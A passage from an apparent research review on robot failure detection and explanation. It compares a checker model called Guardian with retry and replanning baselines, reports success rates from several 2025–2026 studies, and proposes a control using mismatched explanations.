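| Not trained on failures, verdict only | 49% | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, verdict only | 51% | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, with reasoning | 54% | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Most of the benefit came without written reasons. In the disturbed trials, a trained checker that gave only a verdict added 24 successes, and reasoning added 5 more. Over all 120 real trials, the robot succeeded 8 more times with the reasoning checker than with the verdict-only one, a difference that could be due to chance. The checker that was not trained on failures lowered the number of successes in undisturbed trials from 34 to 28, presumably by interrupting actions that had gone well.

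Writing out its reasoning made Guardian's verdicts more accurate, by 3 points for actions and 6 for plans. The small benefit of reasoning may have come from this added accuracy rather than from the planner reading the reasoning. The researchers could separate the two effects by letting Guardian reason but passing only its verdict to the planner.

Guardian's explanations also depend on how accurately it interprets images. It missed 24% of failed actions, and it was worst at detecting that the right object had ended up in the wrong place. People who checked 300 of its reasoning traces found that the verdict always followed from the trace. Pacaud and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it is a weaker test than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it doesn't show that the trace reports what caused the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the mistake usually began with a false description of the images,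 so a planner that received the trace would be responding to something that had not happened.

### How far trying again can go

A robot without a checker gets one attempt, while Guardian's robot can get several, and none of these experiments includes a robot that repeats its actions without knowing why or whether it failed. That comparison matters because repetition alone can be very effective. In *AEROS* (2026), researchers set a step in a robot's task to fail at random half the time. The robot completed 49% of tasks with one attempt and 79% when it could retry once. For two independent attempts, the expected success rate is:

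1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

When the robot could also reset its position and plan again, it completed all 100 tasks. It needed no explanation for any of this.

Retrying works best when failures are random, though. If a cup is blocking the coffee machine, retrying won't help, and the robot has to find out about the cup. An explanation should therefore help most when failures have a lasting cause. These studies of Guardian, AHA and REFLECT don't report separate results for lasting and random causes.

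Planning again from the robot's new situation can also help, even without an explanation. *Atomic Policy* (2026) tested a robot system with and without this ability. On tasks whose stages depended heavily on one another, success fell from 64.0% to 17.8% when the system could not plan again. On a task with more independent stages, it fell only from 78.7% to 64.4%. A half-open drawer can spoil every later step, so the robot has to account for the drawer's position, but it may not need to know why the drawer stuck.

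Even current models often repeat their mistakes. In *RoboARCade* (2026), models including Fable and Astra controlled robots and retried steps that had failed. After an imprecise movement, the next attempt succeeded in 9% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its set-up, and was imprecise again in 46% to 67%. After a wrong approach, the next attempt succeeded in only 2% to 26% of cases. After a model chose the wrong object, the next attempt never succeeded, but there were at most 14 such attempts per model. Giving robots more time doesn't necessarily help either. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that for two of its failure types, the share of failures that robots had recovered from rose by less than three percentage points after 30 further actions.

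These models evidently need more than another attempt, and a good explanation might help. *RAIDER* (2025), a system that checks a robot's surroundings before explaining a problem, gave correct explanations 88.8% of the time. When a planner received only the explanation, its recovery plans succeeded in 56% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of problem.

Researchers could test whether the reason itself helps by giving the planner an explanation from a different failure, adapting the control that Ross and colleagues used for written questions. None of these robot studies did so. For example, the planner could be told that the gripper had slipped when a cup was actually in the way. If the robot recovered as often as it did with the correct explanation, the explanation would be little more than a signal that something had gone wrong. The same test would be worth running with people, because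 a wrong explanation might make them waste time looking for a fault that isn't there.
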